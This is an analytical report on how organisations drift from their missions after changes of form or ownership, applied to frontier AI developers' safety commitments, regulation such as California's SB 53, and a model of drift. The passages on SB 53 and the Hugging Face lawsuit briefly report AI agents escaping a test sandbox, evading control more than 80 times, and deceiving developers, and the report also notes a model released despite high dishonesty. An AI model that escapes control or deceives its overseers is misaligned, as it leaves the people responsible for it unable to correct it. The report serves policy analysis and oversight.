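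Research on nursing homes that switched from nonprofit to for-profit is less conclusive. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* cites American and Swedish studies in which some measures of quality declined after the switch. Homes that switched from for-profit to nonprofit generally improved, but they had been improving before the switch too. Changes in quality after a conversion may therefore continue earlier trends rather than result from the conversion.

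The effect of private equity varies across medicine. After private equity firms bought hospitals, falls, infections and similar harms to Medicare patients rose by 25.4% relative to other hospitals, according to a study cited in *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans*. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* reports slightly fewer emergency visits after firms bought doctors' practices, and no significant change in hospital admissions.

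### Lenders to the poor

Microfinance lenders offer small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Most began as charities that relied on donations, and some later became companies to raise money from investors and accept savings deposits. Researchers call a shift from poor customers to richer ones "mission drift", and usually measure it by average loan size.

The most notorious case is Compartamos, a Mexican lender that started as a charity in 1990 and became a for-profit company in 2000. It grew from about 60,000 borrowers to more than 600,000 in six years. When it sold shares to the public in 2007, the charities and private investors behind it earned about $425 million (Schmidt and Ramana, 2010, *Mission Drift of large MFIs?*). None of this went to the lender, because the existing owners were selling their own shares. The sale let the owners profit from years of high charges, but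 it didn't cause those charges. Borrowers had been paying close to 100% a year, including tax, since well before the sale.

Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, checked whether the microfinance industry as a whole was moving away from poor customers, using rating agencies' data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008. The average loan did not grow, even though income per person in developing countries nearly doubled. Lenders that earned more per customer made larger loans, but so did those with high costs, and costs mattered more. A lender that becomes more efficient can therefore raise its profits without abandoning its poorest customers.

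Their sample contained only lenders that had agreed to be rated, usually to attract outside funding. They also did not separate lenders that had changed from nonprofit to for-profit from the rest, and left this question to later research.

Wagenaar (2012), in *Institutional transformation and mission drift in microfinance*, studied 1,558 lenders from 1996 to 2010. Of these, 43 changed from charities to for-profit lenders, while another 16 took a new legal form, such as a finance company, but stayed nonprofit. Average loan size, a common measure of drift, grew significantly only among the 43. The share of women among borrowers, another common measure, was no lower among the 43 than among the 16. The comparison is useful because the 16 also faced many of the new rules and costs that come with any reorganisation. But 16 is a small group, and the lenders reported their own figures.

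D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues (2016), in *From NGOs to banks*, compared 66 lenders before and after they changed from charities into companies with shareholders. They estimate that the change lowered interest charges by 3.9 percentage points and running costs by 1.1 points. Average loans rose from $566 to $1,368, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. These estimates depend on predictions, up to seven years ahead, of how each lender would have developed without the change, which can easily be wrong.

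Larger loans are also an ambiguous sign. Mersland, who also worked on this study, told the magazine that the lenders might have moved to richer customers, or that better funding might have let them offer existing customers loans of a more useful size. CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* points out that lenders keep a customer's first loans small to limit their risk. Suppose a lender offers $100 to new customers and $500 to those who have repaid for several years. If half its customers are new, the average loan is $300. If its growth then slows and only a fifth are new, the average rises to $420, even if the lender has turned no poor people away.

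The flat industry average is compatible with the growth among converted lenders, because the 43 conversions in Wagenaar's data make up less than 3% of all lenders. Even if all 43 had doubled their loans, the average across lenders would have risen by only a few per cent. An industry can therefore appear to keep to its mission while most of the organisations that change their form drift away from it.

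### Companies owned by foundations

In Denmark, foundations control several large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. These industrial foundations have no owners, and their charters usually require them to look after the company and give money to good causes. They resemble the OpenAI Foundation and, to a lesser degree, Anthropic's trust, which appoints directors but has no financial stake.

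*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by the economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues, compares Danish companies owned by foundations with companies that had other kinds of owner. The foundations rarely sold their holdings, and their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. But founders tend to leave a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, which may partly explain why these companies survived longer.

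A company can also keep the same owner without keeping the same mission. Most of these foundations exist partly to preserve the company, so a company fulfills the charter by surviving and prospering. An AI developer's mission might require it to give up its lead or even close down, and the Danish evidence includes almost no test of whether a foundation-owned company would do that.

Charters can change too. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own more than half of the brewer's shares. In 2007 the foundation lowered the minimum to a quarter, provided it kept a majority of the votes, so that the brewer could issue shares to pay for a large takeover. The foundation kept control but gave up part of its claim on the profits.

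A foundation may also use its power to make a company more commercial. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and other independent directors agreed to leave after a dispute with the foundation that controls the company. Novo Nordisk had been losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and the foundation wanted faster change.

Hansmann and Thomsen have also studied how foundations supervise their companies, using data on 113 Danish firms. Companies earned more when the foundation kept its distance, for example by having few of its own board members serve on the company's board. The researchers think distance raises profits because it makes a foundation behave more like an ordinary investor. They didn't test whether separate boards make a company safer, so their result is weak support for the critics who object that most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit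 on the company's board.

### Whether public benefit status changes conduct

There is much less evidence about public benefit corporations (PBCs), partly because the form dates only from about 2010. J. Haskell Murray's *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) found that, in an early group of about 100 PBCs, fewer than one in ten had published the yearly report that state laws required. Many were tiny businesses that may not have known about the requirement, so large companies with legal departments would probably comply more often.

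Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon showed in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021) that ordinary venture capital firms were willing to invest in PBCs. Nearly 300 of these companies had raised a total of about $2.5 billion. This suggests that investors didn't expect PBC status to reduce their returns much, perhaps because they didn't expect it to change the companies' decisions.

No good study appears to exist on whether companies treat customers or the public differently after they become PBCs. A simple comparison with other companies would reveal little about the effect of the form, because founders who choose it probably care more about social purposes to begin with. Until someone separates that effect from the founders' motives, PBC status is better seen as permission to put the mission first than as evidence that a company will.

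### How far the results apply to AI developers

The finding most likely to apply to AI developers is that owners under pressure to earn more save money where outsiders can't see it. The nursing homes cut assistants' hours while adding registered nurses. An AI developer under similar pressure might keep publishing safety reports and training its models to refuse dangerous requests while spending less time looking for problems nobody has noticed yet. The contrast between the two hospital studies is weak evidence that closer public monitoring would help, but the nursing-home ratings suggest that publishing results may not be enough.

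The recovery that Picone and colleagues saw is much less likely to carry over to AI developers. Hospital managers can count deaths and reverse a bad decision within a couple of years. If safety cuts raise a developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.5%, it will still, on average, get through 199 years out of 200 without one. Its managers could take the clean record as proof that the cuts were harmless. Smaller accidents may give some warning, but only if they have the same causes as the large ones.

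Patients and borrowers deal directly with the organisation that might harm them, and some can complain, sue or go elsewhere. Many victims of a misused or uncontrolled AI system would never have been its customers. Even perfectly informed customers might keep buying from a careless developer, because most of the danger falls on others. In this respect, developers have a stronger temptation than hospitals to skimp on safety. But journalists, governments and safety-minded employees watch frontier developers far more closely than anyone watches a typical nursing home, and a developer's managers could also be among the victims of a catastrophe.

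Money also has a more mixed effect in AI. In the German hospitals, outside capital seems to have bought equipment used mainly to save lives. A developer's new chips can run safety experiments, but they can also train more capable models, which then need better safeguards. More funding could increase safety research and still leave the developer further behind the risks it has to manage.

Danish foundations are stable partly because their companies borrow little and grow at a pace they can afford. Anthropic has promised to spend about six times as much on computing as it has in hand. Foundation ownership might last just as long under that financial strain, but the Danish companies provide little evidence either way.

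None of these studies shows what share of organisations changed their conduct. An 11% rise in deaths could mean that every nursing home became slightly worse or that a few became much worse. On legal form, Wagenaar's data show that 43 of the 631 lenders that began as charities, or about 7%, became for-profit during the years she observed. The share is likely to be much higher among frontier developers, because a small lender can serve its village for decades without outside investors, while an AI developer that stays small soon falls behind the frontier.

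## What the cases share, where they differ and what slowed the change

Researchers who study hospitals and lenders can count the organisations that stayed the same as well as those that changed. The public record of AI developers is more skewed towards dropped promises, because kept ones usually don't make the news. The last five rows of the table therefore list promises that developers have kept so far, with the date when each came due or came under pressure.

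| Commitment | Made | Changed or tested | Time between | Reason given | What replaced it | Who could have stopped the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: stop competing with a safer project close to AGI | 2018 | April 2026, omitted but not withdrawn | 8 years | None | An expectation of working with others on safety | The Foundation's board |
| OpenAI: cap investors' returns | 2019 | October 2025 | Over 6 years | Investors were refusing the capped form | Ordinary shares, 26% of them for the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board and two attorneys general |
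| OpenAI: 20% of its computing power for Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | Closer integration with other research | Work spread across other teams | OpenAI's board |
| OpenAI: a safety framework with no exception for careless rivals | December 2023 | April 2025 | 16 months | One company's restraint protects few people | A conditional right to lower safeguards | The board's safety committee |
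| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 months | Careless rivals and blurry thresholds | Risk Reports and two narrow promises to delay | Anthropic's board |
| Google: no AI for weapons | 2018 | February 2025 | Over 6 years | AI had spread, and democracies should lead | Human oversight and respect for international law | Alphabet's leaders |
| Google DeepMind: hold back an unsafe model or add other measures | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months | Unclear | Conditions for acceptable risk | Google's leaders |
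| xAI: benefit corporation status | March 2023 | By May 2024 | 14 months | None | An ordinary company | Musk |
| xAI: no release at a dishonesty rate of 50% or more | August 2025 | Broken in August 2025, dropped in June 2026 | 6 days, then 10 months | The model was for coding | Risks must be "acceptable" | Musk |
| OpenAI: nonprofit control | 2019 | December 2024 | Over 5 years | Kept | Narrower control | The attorneys general |
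| OpenAI: extra safeguards for Critical capability | April 2025 | August 2026 | 16 months | Kept | Nothing | The board's safety committee |
| OpenAI: a second director who serves only the nonprofit | October 2025 | September 2026 | 11 months | Kept | Nothing | The attorneys general |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards before an ASL-3 release | September 2023 | May 2025 | 20 months | Kept | A slightly narrower security standard | Anthropic's board |
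| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Before 2026 | February 2026 | Unclear | Kept | Nothing | Anthropic's board |

### Why a list of reversals misleads

Nine of these fourteen promises changed, but that isn't an estimate of how often developers go back on their word, because nobody has a complete list of their promises. Suppose they made 40 promises and dropped a tenth of the remaining ones each year. After three years they would have dropped 11 and kept 29. Somebody who collected only the reversals would find 11 promises that lasted about a year and a half on average, even though the average promise would last about ten years at that rate.

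The same effect makes recent promises seem less durable than old ones. The changed promises from 2018 and 2019 lasted more than six years and those made since 2023 lasted less than two and a half, but a promise made in 2023 can't have lasted six years yet. Seven of the nine changes came between February 2025 and June 2026, whatever the age of the promise, which suggests that conditions in those months mattered more than how old a promise was.

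Treating every surviving promise as kept would be the opposite mistake. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts Magic, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. A company whose models never come near its threshold keeps such a promise without giving anything up. A fair rate of kept promises would cover only those that had become hard to keep, and outsiders often can't tell which those are.

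### Which causes fit which cases

The need for capital best explains OpenAI's changes of legal form, and it helps explain why xAI joined a richer company. It does not explain Google's changes, because Google had plenty of money when it dropped its ban on weapons and its promise to hold back models.

Anthropic's case is harder to judge. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would drop policies like Anthropic's once these became inconvenient. According to Gallagher, they reasoned that the investors and chip suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety rules that cut into returns, so even a developer with good motives would have to act like any other business. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment 19 months later, but there is no sign that an investor asked it to.

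A change of owner explains what happened to DeepMind's terms of sale, since Google could ignore them once it owned the company. That explanation doesn't fit the timing at xAI or Anthropic. xAI broke its honesty limit months before SpaceX bought it, and Musk controlled both companies anyway. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment nearly nine months before it sold shares to the public, although its leaders may already have had a sale in mind. The nursing-home results are a reason to watch Anthropic now that it has listed, but they don't explain why it gave up the commitment in February.

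The departure of cautious people partly explains the change at OpenAI. Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman had left the board before the company proposed to end nonprofit control. But the leaders of Superalignment resigned after managers had reportedly refused their requests for chips, so their departure was at least partly a result of the change. Anthropic's case is strong evidence against this explanation, because its seven founders stayed and Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of such policies, led the rewrite of its safety policy. Hassabis also stayed at Google and defended its new position on weapons.

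The OpenAI revolt of November 2023 is the only good example of staff wealth having an effect, and the employees had other reasons to revolt too. Anthropic's employees also stood to lose money when the company defied the Pentagon, but it did so anyway. Wealth might have a less visible effect by making people slower to object, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Competition between close rivals explains more of the changes than any other motive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wrote rivals' behaviour into their safety frameworks. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan told *Time* that Anthropic couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". The clustering of the changes supports this explanation, since several developers had models of similar strength by 2025. Still, companies may prefer to blame competition because it sounds better than wanting money.

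Rivalry is a weaker explanation for the neglect of Superalignment, because OpenAI had the strongest public model for most of that period. It also doesn't explain why xAI gave up its benefit corporation status, which placed almost no burden on it. Rivalry can't be decisive every time, because Anthropic refused military work even though OpenAI was ready to take it.

Whether a company keeps a safety commitment seems to depend on how far keeping it would set the company back in the race. Anthropic risked a lot of revenue by refusing the Pentagon, and OpenAI spent several weeks on extra safeguards for Astra, but neither had to give up its place at the frontier. Anthropic's old pause commitment might have required it to do so. xAI is an exception, since it broke its honesty limit when it could have obeyed it by delaying one coding model.

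The last suspected cause is that a company can rewrite its commitments without anyone else's agreement. This gives the company an opportunity to change them, but not a motive. It was true of all the safety frameworks and of Google's principles. It doesn't explain what happened to the Superalignment pledge, which OpenAI could neglect without rewriting anything, and companies have kept some promises that they were free to change.

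OpenAI offers the best comparison. In December 2024 it proposed to end nonprofit control, but two state attorneys general could sue, and it kept that control in a narrower form. Four months after the proposal, it added the competitor clause to its safety framework, a change that needed no outsider's consent. One pair of decisions is weak evidence, and the two promises differed in other ways. Still, the pair fits the rest of the record, in which competition gives companies most of their motive to change a commitment, and they can act on it when they control the text.

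### Promises that are best to make and later best to break

Economists call a promise time-inconsistent if making it is the best choice now but breaking it will be the best choice later, even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a developer considers promising to pause for six months if its models become dangerous. The promise would bring it staff, customers and goodwill worth $1 billion. The developer sees a 20% chance that it will have to pause, and a pause would cost it $3 billion. The expected cost of keeping the promise is therefore $0.6 billion, so a promise it will keep is worth a net $0.4 billion.

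Then its models do become dangerous. The developer already has the staff and the goodwill. Breaking its promise would cost it $0.8 billion in lost trust, less than the $3 billion it would cost to keep it. So it breaks the promise, though it may have made it sincerely.

Outsiders who foresee this will give the developer nothing for its promise, so it loses the $0.4 billion it could have gained by binding itself. A developer therefore has a selfish reason to want someone else to punish it for breaking its word. In this example, the penalty would have to exceed $2.2 billion.

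Concern for the public can also lead managers to keep the promise, but it has less effect when rivals are close. If the managers value the harm that a pause would prevent at $2.5 billion, breaking the promise costs them $3.3 billion in all, and they pause. If careless rivals would cause four-fifths of that harm anyway, the pause prevents only $0.5 billion of it, breaking the promise costs $1.3 billion, and even conscientious managers will carry on.

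The developer could have predicted this change of mind on the first day, which makes it different from learning. Hermle and Leicht did predict it, so Anthropic's reversal is harder to explain by experience alone.

### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, publishes an AI Safety Index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to the protection of whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent every company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts applied absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against one another.

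| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |

The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, got a D- or an F overall. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Small changes in the grades mean little. For example, OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute gives it a C+ in one place in the text.

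The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their promises to pause unilaterally as models approached danger. Meta is not in the first table, so the pattern extends beyond the developers listed there. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still quoted Meta's promise to stop developing any model that reached its critical threshold if the company couldn't reduce the risk. Meta therefore probably weakened the promise in the first half of 2026.

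One reviewer thought Anthropic's decision to drop its most important promise had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's overall grade stayed the same, and the panel still gave its framework the highest mark, partly for its detailed thresholds and provisions for outside review.

The Future of Life Institute's index also reports an industry-wide turn to military work, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversing earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. xAI and Mistral were already seeking defence contracts. Because four companies changed course within two years, government demand and fear of losing contracts to rivals are more likely causes than anything peculiar to one company.

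The remaining limits can be narrower than they sound. Reporters asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic can therefore keep its promise about autonomous weapons while Claude helps people choose targets.

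The index has serious limits. Its staff can't verify what companies tell them, and a secretive company may look worse than it is. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its worries. One indicator gives credit for answering the institute's survey, and another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards.

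These biases matter more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by comparing successive versions of their policies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, citing the fact that more than half of the companies now take part. But for the first time xAI, whose grade fell, did not answer.

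### Calls for a pause if rivals join

In 2026, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute explains that these offers depended on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping together on the same terms, which others could verify. No company offered to stop first, and none specified what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

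A developer loses nothing by making such an offer until the others accept, so the offer is weak evidence that it cares about safety. But a joint pause would be easier to keep than a lone one. If the developer in the earlier example did not fall behind its rivals, its pause might cost $0.5 billion instead of $3 billion. That is less than the $0.8 billion it would lose by breaking its word, so it would keep the promise even without a penalty.

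The hard part then becomes meeting the conditions. A company that wanted a joint pause would help develop ways to verify one and say in advance what should trigger it. Outsiders can look for that work, which would help them tell a serious offer from a convenient one. OpenAI and Anthropic have since each interrupted some training on their own, but only for weeks.

### What California's law requires

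In January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) gave the state's attorney general the power to enforce safety frameworks. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of models they use internally (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

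The law doesn't specify where the thresholds should be or what a company must do when a model crosses one, so a framework with no promise to pause could comply. Companies must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

A developer can rewrite its framework at any time, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define a material change. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. Developers can therefore still weaken their promises, though it is harder to do so quietly. For example, xAI could lawfully drop its honesty limit in June as long as it explained why within 30 days.

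Anthropic, which had publicly supported SB 53, also left itself room to change its commitments. Just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had kept outside the law.

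Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and a California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a $1 million fine would be less than a two-thousandth of the amount needed to make the developer keep its commitment. A ruling against a company would also damage its reputation, which could easily matter more than the fine.

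Enforcement of SB 53 depends on somebody noticing a breach. The law protects safety employees who report violations but, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects, it provides no systematic way to check compliance. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, expects enforcement to rely on news reports, employee tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

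### The first alleged breach and the Hugging Face case

The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, the watchdog where Gallagher works, alleged that the release lacked the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own framework required at that level.

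Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's defence that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this and was relying on indirect tests.

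Several outside researchers thought the wording was clear. OpenAI weakened its position by publishing its interpretation with the model, when the stricter reading would already have delayed the release. If the text was ambiguous, the company could have clarified it earlier. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or court ruling appears to have followed.

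The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a gap in SB 53, which requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. It exempts only tests designed to provoke that deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore simplifies slightly when it says that the law covers only death, injury and catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Still, OpenAI had a good case that it didn't have to report the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that there is more work to do.

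California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pursued OpenAI anyway. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for information in late September, and Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. However, an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law.

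California's attorney general, Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. He says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company allegedly answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If even a state attorney general struggles to learn what happened, voluntary disclosure is a poor way to detect drift.

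*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to change OpenAI's practices and take any profits from the risky ones. These remedies could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

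The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose job is to supervise the company. Bonta had said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his agreement with OpenAI ensured that "safety will be prioritized". He evidently no longer trusts the agreement to do this without a court order.

### New York and Europe

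New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the version that the governor and legislators agreed on in December 2025, companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act may bring faster warnings than California's law, but companies still decide what to promise in their frameworks.

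The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI places more limits on that choice. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a rule that signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. SB 53 has no such minimum. The rule resembles Anthropic's promise to define each new danger level in advance, which the company dropped in March 2025.

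The European rules also carry much larger penalties. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide yearly revenue, or $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion. The maximum fine would close just over half of the $2.2 billion gap in the earlier example.

Stricter minimum standards could also keep bad rules in place. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers California's flexibility a strength because the technology changes too fast for officials to define best practice. She agrees that officials shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't want the companies to write them either. Her model is American accounting, in which an independent board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Under that system, a developer that wanted a weaker rule would have to persuade people who don't benefit from its next release.

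## How much drift weakens the argument for entry

A careful developer does most of its good late, and only if it is still careful by then, so its supporters should count only part of the good they expect from it. A small model shows how large that part might be. All its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the quantities they represent.

### The basic model

Suppose a new developer starts out careful. If it is still as careful when companies build the most dangerous systems, its entry cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by D percentage points. Its entry also adds C points, because one more competitor speeds up the race. If D is 4 and C is 1, a developer that is certain to stay careful lowers the risk by 3 points, for example from 20% to 17%.

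The annual drift rate, d, is the chance in a given year that a developer which is still careful stops being so. If the most dangerous systems are T years away, the developer has to get through each of those years in turn. Its persistence, the chance that it is still careful at the end, is

S = (1 − d)^T

Assume for now that a developer that has drifted does exactly as well as whoever would otherwise hold its place. It then brings no benefit, but the C points remain, so the net benefit of entry is

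D × S − C

With a drift rate of 15% a year and eight years to go, persistence is 0.85^8, or about 0.27. The expected benefit shrinks from 4 points to 1.1, which leaves 0.1 after subtracting C. At 20% a year, persistence is about 0.17 and entry makes a catastrophe 0.3 points more likely.

| Annual drift rate | Still careful after 8 years | Net benefit, 8 years | Still careful after 3 years | Net benefit, 3 years |
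|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +3.0 | 100% | +3.0 |
| 5% | 66% | +1.7 | 86% | +2.4 |
| 10% | 43% | +0.7 | 73% | +1.9 |
| 15% | 27% | +0.1 | 61% | +1.5 |
| 20% | 17% | −0.3 | 51% | +1.0 |

Entry breaks even when persistence equals C divided by D, which is 0.25 here. Over eight years, that means a drift rate of about 16% a year, at which a developer has an even chance of drifting within four years. Over three years, the break-even rate is 37% a year. These rates depend only on the ratio of C to D, so they are the same for someone who thinks a careful developer would cut the risk by 20 points and add 5.

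Not knowing the drift rate makes entry look better. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, for an average of 15%. The chance of staying careful for eight years is then the average of 66% and 10%, or 38%, compared with 27% at a known rate of 15%. The net benefit rises to about 0.5 points. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the developer is unusually stable, so it would be very useful to be able to identify stable developers in advance.

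### Where D and C might come from

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes situations that help illustrate D. In one, a leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on making its AI systems safe. In a worse one, a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power. A careful developer in the lead could move the world from the worse situation to the better one. If this shift would cut the risk by 16 points, and the developer has a one-in-four chance of being in the lead when it matters, D is 4.

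People who agree that the danger is serious still disagree about how much a few months of caution can achieve. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland replies that making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a careful company may still help, but it can't make the risks very small on its own.

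The size of C is just as disputed. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* acknowledged in 2023 that readers worried about AI often assumed careful developers did more harm than good. Defenders of these developers answer that the money and talent would have gone to other AI companies anyway, which would make C close to zero.

Recent economic work gives a reason to doubt that answer. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. A new developer can therefore make the race more dangerous even if every dollar and researcher it attracts would otherwise have gone to a rival.

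In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gets a much larger effect than the 1 point assumed here. In his main example, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. As companies join, each has more rivals to beat and takes into account a smaller share of the danger it causes, so it puts more of its computing power into making AI more capable. But Gan took the 75% as an input from a pessimistic scenario, and every company in his model spends the same share on safety. His figures leave out anything a careful newcomer would do better, so they aren't an estimate of what Anthropic or OpenAI did to the race. They do show that C could be large compared with D. If C were 2 points instead of 1, the break-even drift rate over eight years would fall from 16% to about 8%.

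A careful newcomer might also slow its rivals down. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the economists find that when one company convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too. But rivals who expect the newcomer to drift have little reason to slow down, so the prospect of drift may increase the harm from entry as well as reduce the benefit. In Gan's model, even restraint that everybody believes in makes rivals speed up slightly if the commercial prize is small enough.

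### What happens after a developer drifts

The basic model treats a drifted developer as no better than the company that would otherwise hold its place. In practice it will probably keep some of its safety staff, methods and habits. If a share r of its original advantage survives, the net benefit is

D × (S + r × (1 − S)) − C

With r at 0.25, a drifted developer still lowers the risk by 1 point. At a drift rate of 20%, this changes the net result from −0.3 to +0.5. In this example, no drift rate could make entry harmful on balance, because the remaining 1-point reduction is enough to offset the harm entry causes.

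There is some evidence that r is above zero for the larger developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both weakened important promises and still got the two highest overall scores in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. But those scores mostly reflect how the companies handle present models, and this calculation depends on the advantage they will have when their models are most dangerous.

The basic model also assumes a constant yearly drift rate, which ignores how the pressure changes over time. Gan's example covers an 18-month period that ends with AI surpassing human scientists in every field, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Those are also the months when a lead is most valuable and a developer would lose most by pausing. If a developer that has stayed careful until then has an even chance of giving in to the pressure, its persistence is half of what the formula gives.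 At a drift rate of 15%, the net result then falls from +0.1 to −0.5 (with r set back to zero), and the break-even rate falls to about 8%. Outsiders would get almost no warning, because the developer's record up to that point would be good.

A drifted developer might even be worse than the rest of the field. Its reputation for care can help it hire people who would refuse to work for an openly careless company, and a government may watch it less closely because of that reputation. If r is −0.25, drift adds 1 point of risk on top of the risk from entry itself. The net result at a drift rate of 15% is about −0.6, and entry breaks even at a rate of about 11%.

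So how bad a developer becomes can matter more than how soon it drifts. With r at 0.25, entry at a 15% drift rate is still worth about +0.4 points even if half of the careful developers give way at the end. A founder who can't do much about the pressure to drift may still be able to protect some of the advantage, for example by giving outside evaluators rights the company can't withdraw.

### Objections to discounting for drift

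#### Rivals drift too

All developers face similar pressure, so a careful one might remain safer than its rivals even as the whole industry becomes less safe. Suppose a careful developer would create a 6% risk of catastrophe if it led the field, while a typical rival would create a 10% risk. If pressure adds 3 points to both, the gap is still 4 points and the argument for entry is as strong as before.

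*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides evidence that companies are drifting together, at least on paper. Zhu compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of classification, and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the entries. The figure counts a trivial loosening the same as the loss of a pause commitment, so it is better evidence of the direction of change than of its size.

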